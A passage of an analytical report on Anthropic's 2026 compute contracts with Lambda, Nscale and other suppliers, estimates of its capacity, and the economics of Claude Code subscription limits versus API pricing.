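In the same filings, Nscale reports the value of its active contracts and a much larger total that also includes contracts it has signed but not yet started to fulfill.

| Nscale | Active | Active and contracted | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract value, August 31 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| GPUs, August 31 | About 25,000 | 461,000 | 5% |
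| Data centers, August 31 | 5 | 17 | 29% |
| Contract value, November 12 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6% |

EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) confirms that Nscale's total contract value was $103.4 billion on August 31, of which $2.6 billion was active. The other $100.8 billion was contracted but not yet active. The Anthropic agreements make up 43% of the total, and Microsoft's contracts, worth about $43.8 billion, bring the combined share to 85%.

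Nscale had not received even the $2.6 billion. Stanciuc explains that a contract counts in full on the day it is signed, while revenue arrives over the years the company provides the service. According to TechFeed, Nscale has told investors that its signed contracts could bring in about $18.1 billion a year, a figure it labels illustrative. Nscale's revenue in all of 2025 was $33 million.

Any company that has just signed a six-year contract for an unfinished building will have a wide gap like this, so the gap alone isn't suspicious. The active part more than doubled between August 31 and November 12, so Nscale is bringing some sites into service. None of that growth can have come from Anthropic's building in West Virginia, which won't open for at least another year.

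### The $80 billion and what it buys

Many reports added the two deals together, $35 billion for Lambda and $45 billion for Nscale, to get $80 billion. The total is $79.6 billion with the exact maximum from Nscale's filing. It covers payments over six years for each deal, not money Anthropic spent in the last week of August. If each deal's payments are spread evenly, Anthropic will pay about $13.3 billion a year once both sites are fully running, from some point in 2028.

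The two deals differ in size, so a fair comparison needs a price per unit. A convenient one is the megawatt-year, which is one megawatt of computing capacity rented for one year. To get the price, divide the value of the contract by the number of years times the number of megawatts:

- Lambda: $35 billion ÷ (6 × 350) = about $16.7 million per megawatt-year.
- Nscale: $45 billion ÷ (6 × 460) = about $16.3 million per megawatt-year.

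| | Lambda | Nscale |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value | $35 billion | Up to $44.6 billion |
| Length | Six years | Six years |
| Capacity | About 350 MW | About 460 MW |
| Site | Nueces County, Texas | Monarch campus, West Virginia |
| Price per megawatt-year | $16.7 million | $16.3 million |
| First capacity expected | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest | End of 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Active on September 14, 2026 | None | None |

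The prices per megawatt differ by only 2%, which is too little to mean anything when the capacities are so roughly rounded. The two suppliers are a thousand miles apart and have different landlords and lenders, so the similar prices suggest a going rate for new Nvidia capacity in the summer of 2026. Neither deal looks like a bargain or an act of desperation. However, companies measure megawatts differently. Hut 8's 352 megawatts is the power available to the computers themselves. If Nscale's 460 also includes cooling, Anthropic is paying Nscale more for each megawatt of computing.

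The unit price also helps resolve a disagreement about the size of the Texas deal. 정 gives 700 megawatts, twice the usual figure. At that size, Anthropic would be paying Lambda $8.3 million per megawatt-year, half of what it agreed to pay Nscale in the same week. A discount that large would need an explanation. The 700 figure probably describes the whole campus instead, since Hut 8's two leases total 704 megawatts.

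Nscale's totals allow a rough estimate of the price per chip. On August 31 it had 461,000 GPUs active or under contract and 1.37 gigawatts of capacity to run them, or about three kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 460 megawatts would power around 155,000 GPUs, and Anthropic would pay about $48,000 a year for each, or $5.50 an hour. Nscale's totals mix several generations of chips, so the real number for Vera Rubin could be quite different. The estimate of 155,000 does fit within the 194,000 Vera Rubin GPUs that Nscale has on order for all its sites, according to TechFeed.

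Together the deals come to about 810 megawatts. When Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit in May, it credited a SpaceX site of just over 300 megawatts, along with other recent purchases. The Lambda and Nscale sites have more than two and a half times that site's capacity, and their newer chips should do more work per megawatt. The new sites could make a big difference to what subscribers get in 2028, but they could not help subscribers in September 2026.

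### Progress by December 2026

By early December, neither site was running any work for Anthropic. Hut 8's first milestone in Texas, getting electricity, was due in the first quarter of 2027. In West Virginia, Nscale had still been looking for most of its money in mid-November, and its share sale had not yet happened.

On October 19, EconoTimes' *Nscale Eyes $45 Billion Anthropic AI Deal Ahead of $30 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that Nscale was negotiating a $45 billion agreement with Anthropic. If this was a second deal, it would bring the total for Lambda and Nscale to about $125 billion. But the August contract was for the same amount and had been in a public filing for a month by then, so the story may describe the old deal as if it were still under negotiation.

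Nscale's amended filing doesn't settle which it was, but it shows that no second contract of that size existed by November 12. Nscale still valued its agreements with Anthropic at up to $44.6 billion, and its contracts with all customers had grown by only $2.4 billion since the end of August.

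## Was Anthropic short of computing power when it cut the limit?

Anthropic was probably short of computing power, in the sense that customers wanted more of Claude than the company's long-term capacity could supply. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power that cost significantly more than its long-term supply, and on August 18 it warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. It is much less certain that the shortage forced the 17% cut. Anthropic never said the shortage was the reason, and the cut probably freed only a small part of its capacity.

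### What each supplier had switched on

By early September 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity in eleven months, on top of 1 to 2 gigawatts it had reserved earlier, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Google and Amazon were to supply 11 gigawatts between them. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) links only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of this capacity to specific sites, so at least a third of the total had no known location.

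SpaceX made the largest known delivery of the summer. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, with more than 300 megawatts available within the month. PitchBook (2026) reports that SpaceX's filing gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. InterCapital says the deal also covers a second site, Colossus II.

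Anthropic's amended S-1 lists two agreements with SpaceX (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The size of the later one in megawatts isn't public, but it was probably supplying some capacity by September. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion in the third quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. At $1.25 billion a month, three months come to $3.75 billion, so the other $1.3 billion or so must have paid for something more.

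Most of Google's chips will arrive in 2027 or later. Anthropic has a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but none of that capacity comes online before 2027. InterCapital puts Broadcom's part at about 3.5 gigawatts through 2031. The order may have grown since. After Broadcom's conference call in early September, 22V Research (2026) wrote of 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

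Anthropic also leases more than a gigawatt of TPU systems from a company that investors set up to buy them. By August 12, the first racks (cabinets full of chips) were being installed, and the rest were to follow in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). If the stages are equal in size and evenly spaced, each adds around 65 megawatts, and Anthropic had probably received one or two of them by mid-September.

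Anthropic rents five data centers for those racks through Fluidstack, a cloud company. The chips and the buildings are therefore one block of capacity, though news reports often list them as separate deals. The five sites have room for 1,428 megawatts of computers. Lenders financed them before construction started, and the 245-megawatt site in Louisiana should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

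Amazon's contribution is the biggest unknown. Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly one gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026. Anywhere from very little to most of that gigawatt could have been running by mid-September. Anthropic gave even less detail about its $30 billion agreement for capacity in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, disclosing neither megawatts nor dates. At the price per megawatt in the Lambda and Nscale deals, $30 billion would pay for about 360 megawatts for five years.

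Anthropic's deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, could not have added computing power by the time of the cut. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported the deal on July 22, but the chips don't start arriving until 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

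| Supplier | Agreed capacity | Active on September 14, 2026 | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | Over 300 MW | Over 300 MW, due by early June | – |
| SpaceX, later agreement | Not public | Probably some | Full delivery, date not public |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Unknown | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, the rest undated |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | None | From 2027 |
| Leased TPUs in Fluidstack sites | Over 1 GW of chips, 1.4 GW of buildings | Perhaps 60–130 MW | In stages until about autumn 2027 |
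| Microsoft | $30 billion, megawatts not public | Unknown | Unknown |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW | None | From 2027 |
| Lambda and Nscale | About 810 MW | None | From the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |

The table leaves out several smaller suppliers on ServerNews' list, such as CoreWeave and Akamai, and whatever Anthropic was already using when 2026 began.

### An estimate of the total

In April 2026, OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and called Anthropic compute-constrained, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI wanted its rival to look small, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, also thought that Anthropic had significantly less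 computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI was less certain about Anthropic than about some other companies.

Other estimates are higher. 22V Research puts Anthropic's capacity at 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. Parekh reports that Measured AI, a newsletter on data center construction, estimates growth from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026. The 1.4 figure matches OpenAI's and may come from the memo.

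These are year-end figures, and September 14 was 70% of the way through 2026. If capacity grew steadily, it was 2.5 to 3.2 gigawatts that day by OpenAI's numbers and 3.9 gigawatts by Measured AI's.

Anthropic's spending offers a check that does not depend on either. In the third quarter it spent $9.86 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity. Dividing each part by a plausible price gives a rough capacity:

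1. The long-term part was $4.9 billion for the quarter, or about $19.5 billion a year.
2. Lambda and Nscale charge about $16.5 million per megawatt-year. Parekh gives a cheaper example, $200 million a month for the chips at the 245-megawatt Louisiana site, which is $9.8 million per megawatt-year. At those prices, $19.5 billion a year buys 1.2 to 2.0 gigawatts.
3. The short-term part was about $20 billion a year. Colossus 1 costs $15 billion a year for just over 300 megawatts, or about $50 million per megawatt-year. At that price, the short-term part buys 0.4 gigawatts.

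The total is 1.6 to 2.4 gigawatts, averaged over July to September. It would be higher if Anthropic's older contracts were cheaper than these examples.

| Method | Mid-September 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures, with steady growth | 2.5–3.2 GW | A rival's estimate, made before the SpaceX deal |
| Measured AI's figures, with steady growth | 3.9 GW | Deliveries may come late in the year |
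| Start of 2026 plus known deliveries | 1.8–3.1 GW | Amazon's progress is a guess, and Microsoft is missing |
| Spending divided by price | 1.6–2.4 GW | Depends heavily on the assumed prices |

An estimate of 2.5 gigawatts, give or take one, is about as precise as this evidence allows. That is about 15% of what Anthropic had under contract and, by Parekh's figure, half of what Microsoft's Azure cloud ran on at the end of 2023.

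### Signs of a shortage

Anthropic grew much faster than it had planned. Robo Rhythms' *Anthropic Doubled Claude Limits After May 2026 SpaceX Deal* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted to 80-fold growth in the first quarter of 2026 against a plan for tenfold. Those numbers only make sense as yearly rates, because Epoch AI's figures show Anthropic's annualized revenue growing about fivefold, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. At an 80-fold yearly rate, a business roughly triples in a quarter, while at a tenfold rate it grows to about 1.8 times its size. After three months, Anthropic would have had almost 70% more business than it had planned.

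The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* similarly reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, surprised the company, which "scrambled" to line up suppliers.

Anthropic was almost certainly short of computing power in spring. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reports that in late March, as demand began to exceed its GPU capacity, the company tightened usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, when people in both America and Europe are at work. Claw Times (2026), citing CNBC, reports that in April Anthropic acknowledged "inevitable strain on our infrastructure", which hurt reliability and performance at peak hours.

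The evidence for August is thinner. According to Vonk's paraphrase of the August 18 warning, Anthropic blamed strong demand for its models. Vonk adds that Anthropic did not mention tight capacity or a permanent increase when it announced the earlier extensions. The new limit took effect less than four weeks after the warning, either during the period the warning covered or just after it.

A warning like this is easy to give, and it also prepares customers for bad news. A log of outages and slow responses from late August would be stronger evidence. If Claude was failing at busy hours again, as in April, the promotional limit was probably higher than Anthropic could support. If service was smooth, Anthropic may have been preparing for expected growth or saving money.

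The $5 billion of short-term capacity is the best evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter. The amended S-1 says Anthropic buys this capacity "during periods of high demand" and that it "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts. Colossus 1, for example, costs three times as much per megawatt as Anthropic will pay Lambda and Nscale. Its price per chip is about $7.80 an hour, some 40% more than the estimate for Nscale, even though Nscale's chips will be newer. Anthropic would have had no reason to pay such prices if it had idle machines on cheaper contracts.

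Anthropic kept seeking more computing power after the cut. It has been pressing its partners to switch on sites sooner, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. In October it held talks with Nscale about a second 460-megawatt data center, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). These efforts show that Anthropic expected to need much more capacity in 2027 and 2028, but they are weak evidence of how busy its machines were in September.

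### Do permanent increases follow new capacity?

On May 6, Anthropic connected its limits to its computing power. It doubled the five-hour limit, ended the peak-hour restrictions and raised the API limits for its Opus models, and it credited the SpaceX agreement and its other recent deals for all three changes. Amodei told a developer conference the same day that the SpaceX deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

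Vonk infers from this that, as a rule, Anthropic makes an increase permanent once it has the computing power and offers only temporary increases until then. The dates fit fairly well. Colossus 1 was still up to a month away on May 6, so a firm, near delivery date seems to have been enough for a permanent increase. The weekly increase, which came a week later with no additional site to support it, was temporary.

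The September change also fits the rule, but only loosely. Anthropic made half of the temporary increase permanent without naming any new capacity to support it. The later SpaceX agreement, the first leased TPUs and part of Amazon's gigawatt could all have contributed. The rule is hard to prove wrong when any of several undated deliveries can satisfy it, so the September change adds little support.

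That leaves one good case, which has other explanations. Anthropic made the May announcement at its own conference, where companies like to have good news, and after more than a month of unpopular restrictions. It might have raised the limits anyway and used the SpaceX deal to explain how it could do so. A proper test of the rule would compare the date of every change in the limits with the date each large site started operating. A permanent increase with no new capacity around the same time would count against the rule, and so would a large new site opening without a change in the limits.

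The May increase doubled the five-hour limit, which only let subscribers use up the same weekly allowance faster. Colossus 1 added about 15 to 20% to the 1.4 to 2 gigawatts Anthropic had at the start of the year. That added capacity could not have supported a doubling of everyone's total use, but the May increase didn't require it to. Raising the weekly limit takes more computing power because it lets the heaviest users consume more in total.

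### What competes for the same chips

Anthropic could have kept the promotional level by taking chips away from other work, which used most of them. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, which includes training new models, and an estimated one-third or less went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Parekh reports that Anthropic projected it would spend more than twice as much on training as on inference that year.

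If the same shares held in September, all of Anthropic's customers together were using at most about 830 of the estimated 2,500 megawatts. Claude Code subscribers shared that capacity with users of the Claude chatbot and Cowork, which run on the same models, and with companies that buy through the API. Those companies pay for every token and expect reliable answers for the software they have built on Claude. On May 6, Anthropic used its new capacity to raise limits for both API customers and Claude Code subscribers. Cowork's limits also rose temporarily in June, according to Vonk.

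New models also increase demand for computing power. Before a release, training and testing use chips. Afterwards, Anthropic has to serve the new model while many customers still use the old one, and a larger model needs more computing power for each token it produces. Anthropic can move some work between suppliers because it trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

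To estimate roughly how much the cut saved, suppose that Claude Code subscribers used 300 megawatts and that half of this went to people who used up their whole promotional allowance every week. Both numbers are invented. The cut would reduce those people's use by a sixth, saving 25 megawatts, or 1% of 2.5 gigawatts. People who used slightly less than the full allowance would lose a little too, so the saving would be slightly larger. Even if every subscriber had used the full allowance, it would be only 50 megawatts.

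The saving also doesn't last long. Anthropic's revenue rose by 46.7% from the second quarter to the third. If Claude Code use grew at the same rate, Anthropic would have needed as much capacity for it by early November, about six weeks later, as before the cut, even if every subscriber had been at the limit and the cut had reduced use by the full 17%. But the same growth makes a generous permanent limit expensive, because Anthropic has to provide it to every new subscriber.

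### Peak demand and the weekly limit

A chip that is idle on Sunday night cannot do Monday morning's work in advance, so Anthropic needs enough hardware for the busiest hour of the week. Suppose customers need 100 units of capacity during the 30 weekday hours that Anthropic restricted in spring, and 50 units at all other times. Anthropic needs 100 units of hardware, although average use is only 59.

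Now suppose that 12 of those 100 units serve Claude Code subscribers who reach their weekly limit. How much the cut helps at the peak depends on how they react:

- If they work as usual until the limit stops them, and their reset times are spread evenly over the week, about a sixth of them are waiting for a reset at any moment. Peak demand falls by two units, to 98.
- If they give up overnight jobs first and save their allowance for working hours, peak demand stays at 100, and Anthropic saves capacity only when it already has plenty.
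- If Anthropic instead halves what these subscribers can do during peak hours, peak demand falls by six units, to 94. Many of them can finish the work in the evening, within the same weekly allowance.

A weekly limit is therefore a clumsy way to relieve a shortage at busy hours, and its effect is hard to predict. Vonk, for example, starts heavy jobs right after the weekly reset, whenever that falls, and used the promotion's extra allowance for parallel agents and large code rewrites that could wait. With a lower limit, Vonk would drop these first, but how much that helps Anthropic depends on when they would have run.

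The weekly limit works better against agents that run day and night, which were one of Anthropic's original reasons for introducing it. These agents use as much capacity at peak hours as at night, so stopping them for part of the week lowers peak demand.

Subscribers' off-peak use also takes chip time away from experiments if Anthropic can give idle chips to its researchers at night. In that case, total weekly use matters as much as peak use. Anthropic spends so much of its computing budget on research that this could be a large part of the reason it has a weekly limit at all.

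### The case against shortage as the whole explanation

Anthropic cited capacity in May to explain an increase, and again on August 18 to explain why an increase might not last. It gave no reason in the August 29 thread that announced the 17% reduction. The closest thing to one is Saini's report that the company had evaluated how much Claude Code capacity it could sustain, but "sustain" could refer to chips, money or both.

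The choice of limit is also hard to explain by a shortage at busy hours. Anthropic had responded to such a shortage in March with peak-hour restrictions. In September it reduced total weekly use, but it did not bring those restrictions back or change the doubled five-hour limit, so subscribers could still work in the same large bursts on a weekday morning. The simplest explanation is that by then Anthropic was more concerned about sustained use than about peak-hour demand, though it may instead have wanted to avoid more complaints about peak hours, or have promised too much in May to go back.

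Demand may have eased a little, too. Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to a period when Claude models compared less well with their rivals, and possibly to the season. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half that quarter, but its spending on computing power rose by 77%. Some of the extra spending reflected higher prices, so capacity rose by less than that. Anthropic may still have been short of computing power, but these figures make it harder to argue that the shortage was worse in September than in May, when it introduced the 50% increase.

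A shortage also makes the permanence of the cut hard to explain. A few weeks of short supply would justify a temporary cut, and Anthropic had changed the limit for a few weeks at a time all summer. Instead it set a permanent limit shortly before Amazon's new capacity was due. A cautious company might still do this if it doubted the delivery dates. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists local opposition, grid connections and construction as possible causes of delay, and limiting usage as one of the ways Anthropic might have to respond.

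The strongest reason to look for a cause other than a capacity shortage is that Anthropic could buy more capacity, at a price. Analysts cited by Parekh estimate that the Louisiana site could bring in $1.3 billion a month if it were used only for inference, which is about $64 million per megawatt-year. Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly $50 million per megawatt-year, so even expensive short-term capacity can be profitable when it serves average customers. Anthropic would lose money using that capacity for a subscriber whose flat fee brings in less than about 80% of the average revenue for the same amount of computing, and the heaviest Claude Code users are the most likely to fall below that level.

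## What does a heavy Claude Code subscriber cost Anthropic?

A subscriber who uses the whole allowance of a $200 plan probably costs Anthropic between $700 and $1,700 a month in computing power. The same tokens would cost several thousand dollars at API prices, which is the figure most accounts quote. Most subscribers, though, use far less than they pay for.

### How an agent runs up a bill

After every tool call, Claude Code adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This loop ends when the model responds without calling another tool.

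Each pass through the loop has three parts with different prices:

- **Cached input** is the text from earlier steps, which Anthropic bills at the reduced cache rate.
- **New input** is whatever has joined the conversation since the last step, such as a file or a test report. The model processes it for the first time and stores it in the cache.
- **Output** is what the model writes, including its reasoning.

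The cost of a session is the sum over all its steps:

session cost = Σ (cached input × read price + new input × write price + output × output price)

New input at one step becomes cached input at every later step. If the agent opens a file at step 10 of a 100-step session, Anthropic charges the write price for it once and the read price 90 times. Total cached input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while new input and output grow linearly.

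In practice, most of a coding agent's input comes from the cache. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems. In their cost breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in every phase of the work, despite its low price. In the runs for *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), which used OpenAI's coding agent, 94% of the input came from the cache.

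Bai and colleagues also found that costs are hard to predict. They gave each agent the same problem four times, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive runs, agents reread and re-edited the same files more, but they were not noticeably more successful. Experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens it would take, so a company selling coding agents for a flat fee can't tell much about its costs from the kind of work its customers do.

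### One session at current prices

Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed it at $0.20 per million tokens for cached input and $20 for output. Storing new input for an hour, as Claude Code does on a subscription, costs $8 per million. (The same list puts the cached rate for Sonnet 5.5 at 20 cents, twice the figure Runbear gave.)

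Suppose a session takes 100 steps. The first request contains 30,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and project files. Every later step adds 3,000 tokens, and the model writes 600 tokens at each step.

| Part of the session | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 17,523,000 | $0.20 | $3.50 |
| New input | 327,000 | $8.00 | $2.62 |
| Output | 60,000 | $20.00 | $1.20 |
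| Total | 17,910,000 | | $7.32 |

Without the cache, the session would cost almost $73, because at every step the model would process the whole conversation at the full input price of $4 per million tokens.

Longer sessions cost more per step. If the developer continues for another 100 steps, the total rises to $20.43, nearly three times as much for twice the work. Two separate 100-step sessions would cost $14.64, which is why Anthropic advises users to clear the conversation between unrelated tasks. A break long enough for the cache to expire adds another $2.62, because the model has to store all 327,000 tokens again instead of reading them for 7 cents.

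These step sizes are close to a real developer's. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, recorded four weeks of a colleague's work with Claude Code at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron. The average request contained about 3,400 tokens of newly stored input and produced 630 tokens of output. It carried 477,000 tokens of cached input, far more than the 175,000 in the example, so this developer had very long conversations.

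### From a session to a month

At $7.32 each, 27 sessions use up the $200 price of the upper Max tier. A developer who works 21 days a month reaches that number with fewer than two sessions a day.

| Sessions per working day | Monthly use at API prices | Multiple of the $200 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $154 | 0.8 |
| 2 | $307 | 1.5 |
| 4 | $615 | 3.1 |
| 10 | $1,537 | 7.7 |

An ordinary professional is near the top of this table. Anthropic reports that companies paying by the token spend about $13 per developer per day of use and $150 to $250 a month, and that 90% of users stay below $30 a day. That is about two of the example sessions a day on average, and no more than four for that 90%.

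The Pegatron developer was far beyond the bottom row. In four weeks, their work generated 31,901 requests and 15.3 billion tokens, and 99.3% of the input tokens were cached. Pegatron paid about $8,700, an average of 57 cents per million tokens. Almost seven eighths of that money went to cached input.

The developer used Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for which Anthropic charged 50 cents per million tokens of cached input. A little later, at Opus 5.5's prices, the same month's tokens would have cost much less, about $4,000. An estimate of what a subscription is worth at API prices therefore goes out of date when Anthropic changes those prices, even if the subscriber gets the same service.

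### What a full plan would cost at API prices

The best-known estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which researches chips and AI economics. In June 2026 it bought subscriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI and ran long coding jobs on them until it reached the weekly limits. TechSpot reports that a full month of use on Anthropic's $200 plan came to about $8,000 at API prices, or 40 times the fee. OpenAI's $200 plan came to $14,000. The earlier rule of thumb was $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

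An independent measurement gives a similar result. In March, the Hacker News user aray07 built a tool that logs the limit data Claude Code receives, and put the $200 plan's weekly allowance at $1,300 to $1,900, or $5,600 to $8,200 a month. That estimate is based on only eleven sessions and reflects the old standard limit. At the new one, the same method would give $7,000 to $10,300 a month.

SemiAnalysis published its $8,000 figure four weeks after the promotion began. If it tested during the promotion, the figure falls to about $6,700 under the new standard limits. The two estimates are close enough that $6,700 is a reasonable working number for a full plan at summer 2026 prices.

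aray07's data also suggest how many full sessions fit into a week. At the middle of both ranges, the weekly allowance was eight times the five-hour one. Anthropic has since doubled the five-hour limit and raised the weekly one by 25%, which would leave five full sessions a week, half as many as the earlier illustrations assumed.

aray07 noticed that cached input made up 95% of the tokens but barely moved the usage bar. If Anthropic counts cached input at less than its API price, two subscribers who each use exactly their full allowance could have very different bills at API prices. Someone like the Pegatron developer, with huge cached conversations, would get the most out of the plan.

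paddo mentions a Hacker News user who pays $800 a month for several of the $200 accounts and estimates that they yield about $12,000 of tokens. That is 15 times the fee, well short of 40. It works out at $3,000 per account, less than half of what SemiAnalysis got from one. Someone who left that much unused would hardly need four accounts, unless the five-hour limit was the obstacle or the work came in bursts. Either explanation is possible, and so is a simple mistake, since this is one anonymous person's estimate of their own usage. paddo doesn't rely on the exact multiple and thinks the argument would be the same at eight times the fee.

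### API price and Anthropic's own cost

None of these figures is what Anthropic spends. The API price is a retail price, and it includes a large markup.

SemiAnalysis says Anthropic breaks even on the $200 plan when a subscriber uses about 10% of the allowance. That is $800 of the $8,000 allowance at API prices, so SemiAnalysis must assume that tokens cost Anthropic a quarter of their API price to produce. DSHR (2026), a blog critical of AI companies' finances, calls that assumption implausible.

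In July, SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's gross margin on API sales at above 85%, according to Fireside Alpha (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so that cost would be below 15% of the API price, less than the quarter implied a month earlier. AI Productivity's estimate is lower still, at about a tenth.

Anthropic takes 50% off its list price for both input and output when customers can wait for their answers. It would have little reason to sell at a loss, so its cost is probably below half the list price, at least when its machines have time to spare.

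The price of computing power gives a better estimate. Analysts think the 245-megawatt site in Louisiana could earn $64 million per megawatt-year from inference, while its chips cost Anthropic $9.8 million, or 15% of that revenue. The share rises to 26% at the price Anthropic agreed with Lambda and Nscale, which also covers the building and its operation. This is the best available evidence on the gap because contracts set the costs. But the revenue figure is still an outside estimate, and an error in it would change both percentages.

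SpaceX's short-term capacity costs far more, about 78% of the same revenue.

| Cost as a share of API price | Basis | Full $200 plan, per month | Share of the allowance at which Anthropic breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI Productivity's estimate | $670 | 30% |
| 15% | SemiAnalysis's API margin, Louisiana chips | $1,000 | 20% |
| 25% | SemiAnalysis's break-even point, roughly the Lambda and Nscale price | $1,670 | 12% |
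| 78% | SpaceX price | $5,200 | 4% |

For each subscriber who had been using their full weekly limit, the September cut saves Anthropic between $130 and $330 a month on ordinary capacity and about $1,000 a month on SpaceX's chips.

Which row is right depends on what Anthropic would otherwise do with the computing power. If a lower limit lets it rent less short-term capacity, the last row applies. If Anthropic has to turn away a customer who would have paid the API price, it loses that sale, up to the full $6,700. If the chips would otherwise be idle, as on a quiet night, the extra cost is little more than electricity. AI Productivity makes a related point about a widely repeated figure of $5,000 per heavy user. That is roughly what a company reselling Claude would pay at the API price, so it measures the revenue Anthropic gives up by charging a flat fee, not a bill it has to pay.

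Estimates based on other people's hardware are also unreliable. Peng and colleagues later had the same developer use a smaller open model on Pegatron's own chips. Tokens there cost $2.83 per million, five times what Pegatron had paid Anthropic, mainly because the hardware processed far fewer of them. A company with millions of customers can keep its machines much busier.

### Why the limit acts as a price

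Subscribers pay nothing extra for requests within the weekly limit, then pay the full API price for further requests through usage credits. paddo claims that the limit is the price, but more exactly, the limit is the point where the price of an extra request rises from zero.

A subscriber who uses all of a $200 plan at the new standard limit pays about three cents for each dollar of tokens at API prices, then pays the full API price for any tokens beyond the limit. Someone who used the whole promotional allowance and wanted to keep working at the same rate after September 14 would need about $1,300 of credits a month. A second $200 account is much cheaper, as the Hacker News user with $800 of subscriptions had evidently concluded.

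A limit affects only the people who reach it. Each subscriber uses either what they want or what the limit allows, whichever is less:

total use = Σ min(wanted use, limit)

In an example with ten subscribers, the old standard weekly limit is again set at 100 units. One subscriber wants 200 units a week, two want 140 each and seven want 40 each.

| Subscribers | Wanted use, each | At a limit of 150 | At a limit of 125 | At a limit of 100 |
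|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 150 | 125 | 100 |
| Two | 140 | 140 | 125 | 100 |
| Seven | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total for all ten | 760 | 710 | 655 | 580 |

Lowering the limit from 150 to 125 cuts it by 17%, but total use falls by about 8%, from 710 to 655. The heaviest subscriber loses 25 units, the next two lose 15 each, and the other seven lose none.

Each unit Anthropic takes off the limit saves one unit for every person at the limit. Between 150 and 140 units, only one person is at the limit, so the first ten units cut save ten. Below 140, three people are at the limit, so the next 15 save 45. The saving from the real cut depends on how many subscribers were close to the limit, which Anthropic hasn't said. It could have been tiny if most of the heaviest users wanted only 120 units, or close to the full 17% if most of the use came from people who always ran out.

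Token use varies widely among professional developers. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools (*The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 2026). Over five weeks, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. The top tenth used 45% of all tokens, and they were largely the same people from week to week. If Claude Code subscribers are similar, a limit that affects a small minority can still apply to a large share of total use.

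The usage subscribers lose is probably worth less to them than its API price. When a request costs nothing, people start jobs they would never pay for, and they drop those first when the allowance shrinks. When a JetBrains engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, their commits (saved changes to the code) rose by only about 10%. Commits leave out much of the work, since the company's technical staff also used agents for research, analysis and planning. Subscribers' own choices are better evidence, because anyone who reaches the limit and doesn't buy credits has decided that the next piece of work isn't worth the API price.

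### The July dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic can also save computing power by keeping an expensive model out of the flat fee. It tried to do this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. The 100-step session above would have cost $27 with Fable 5.

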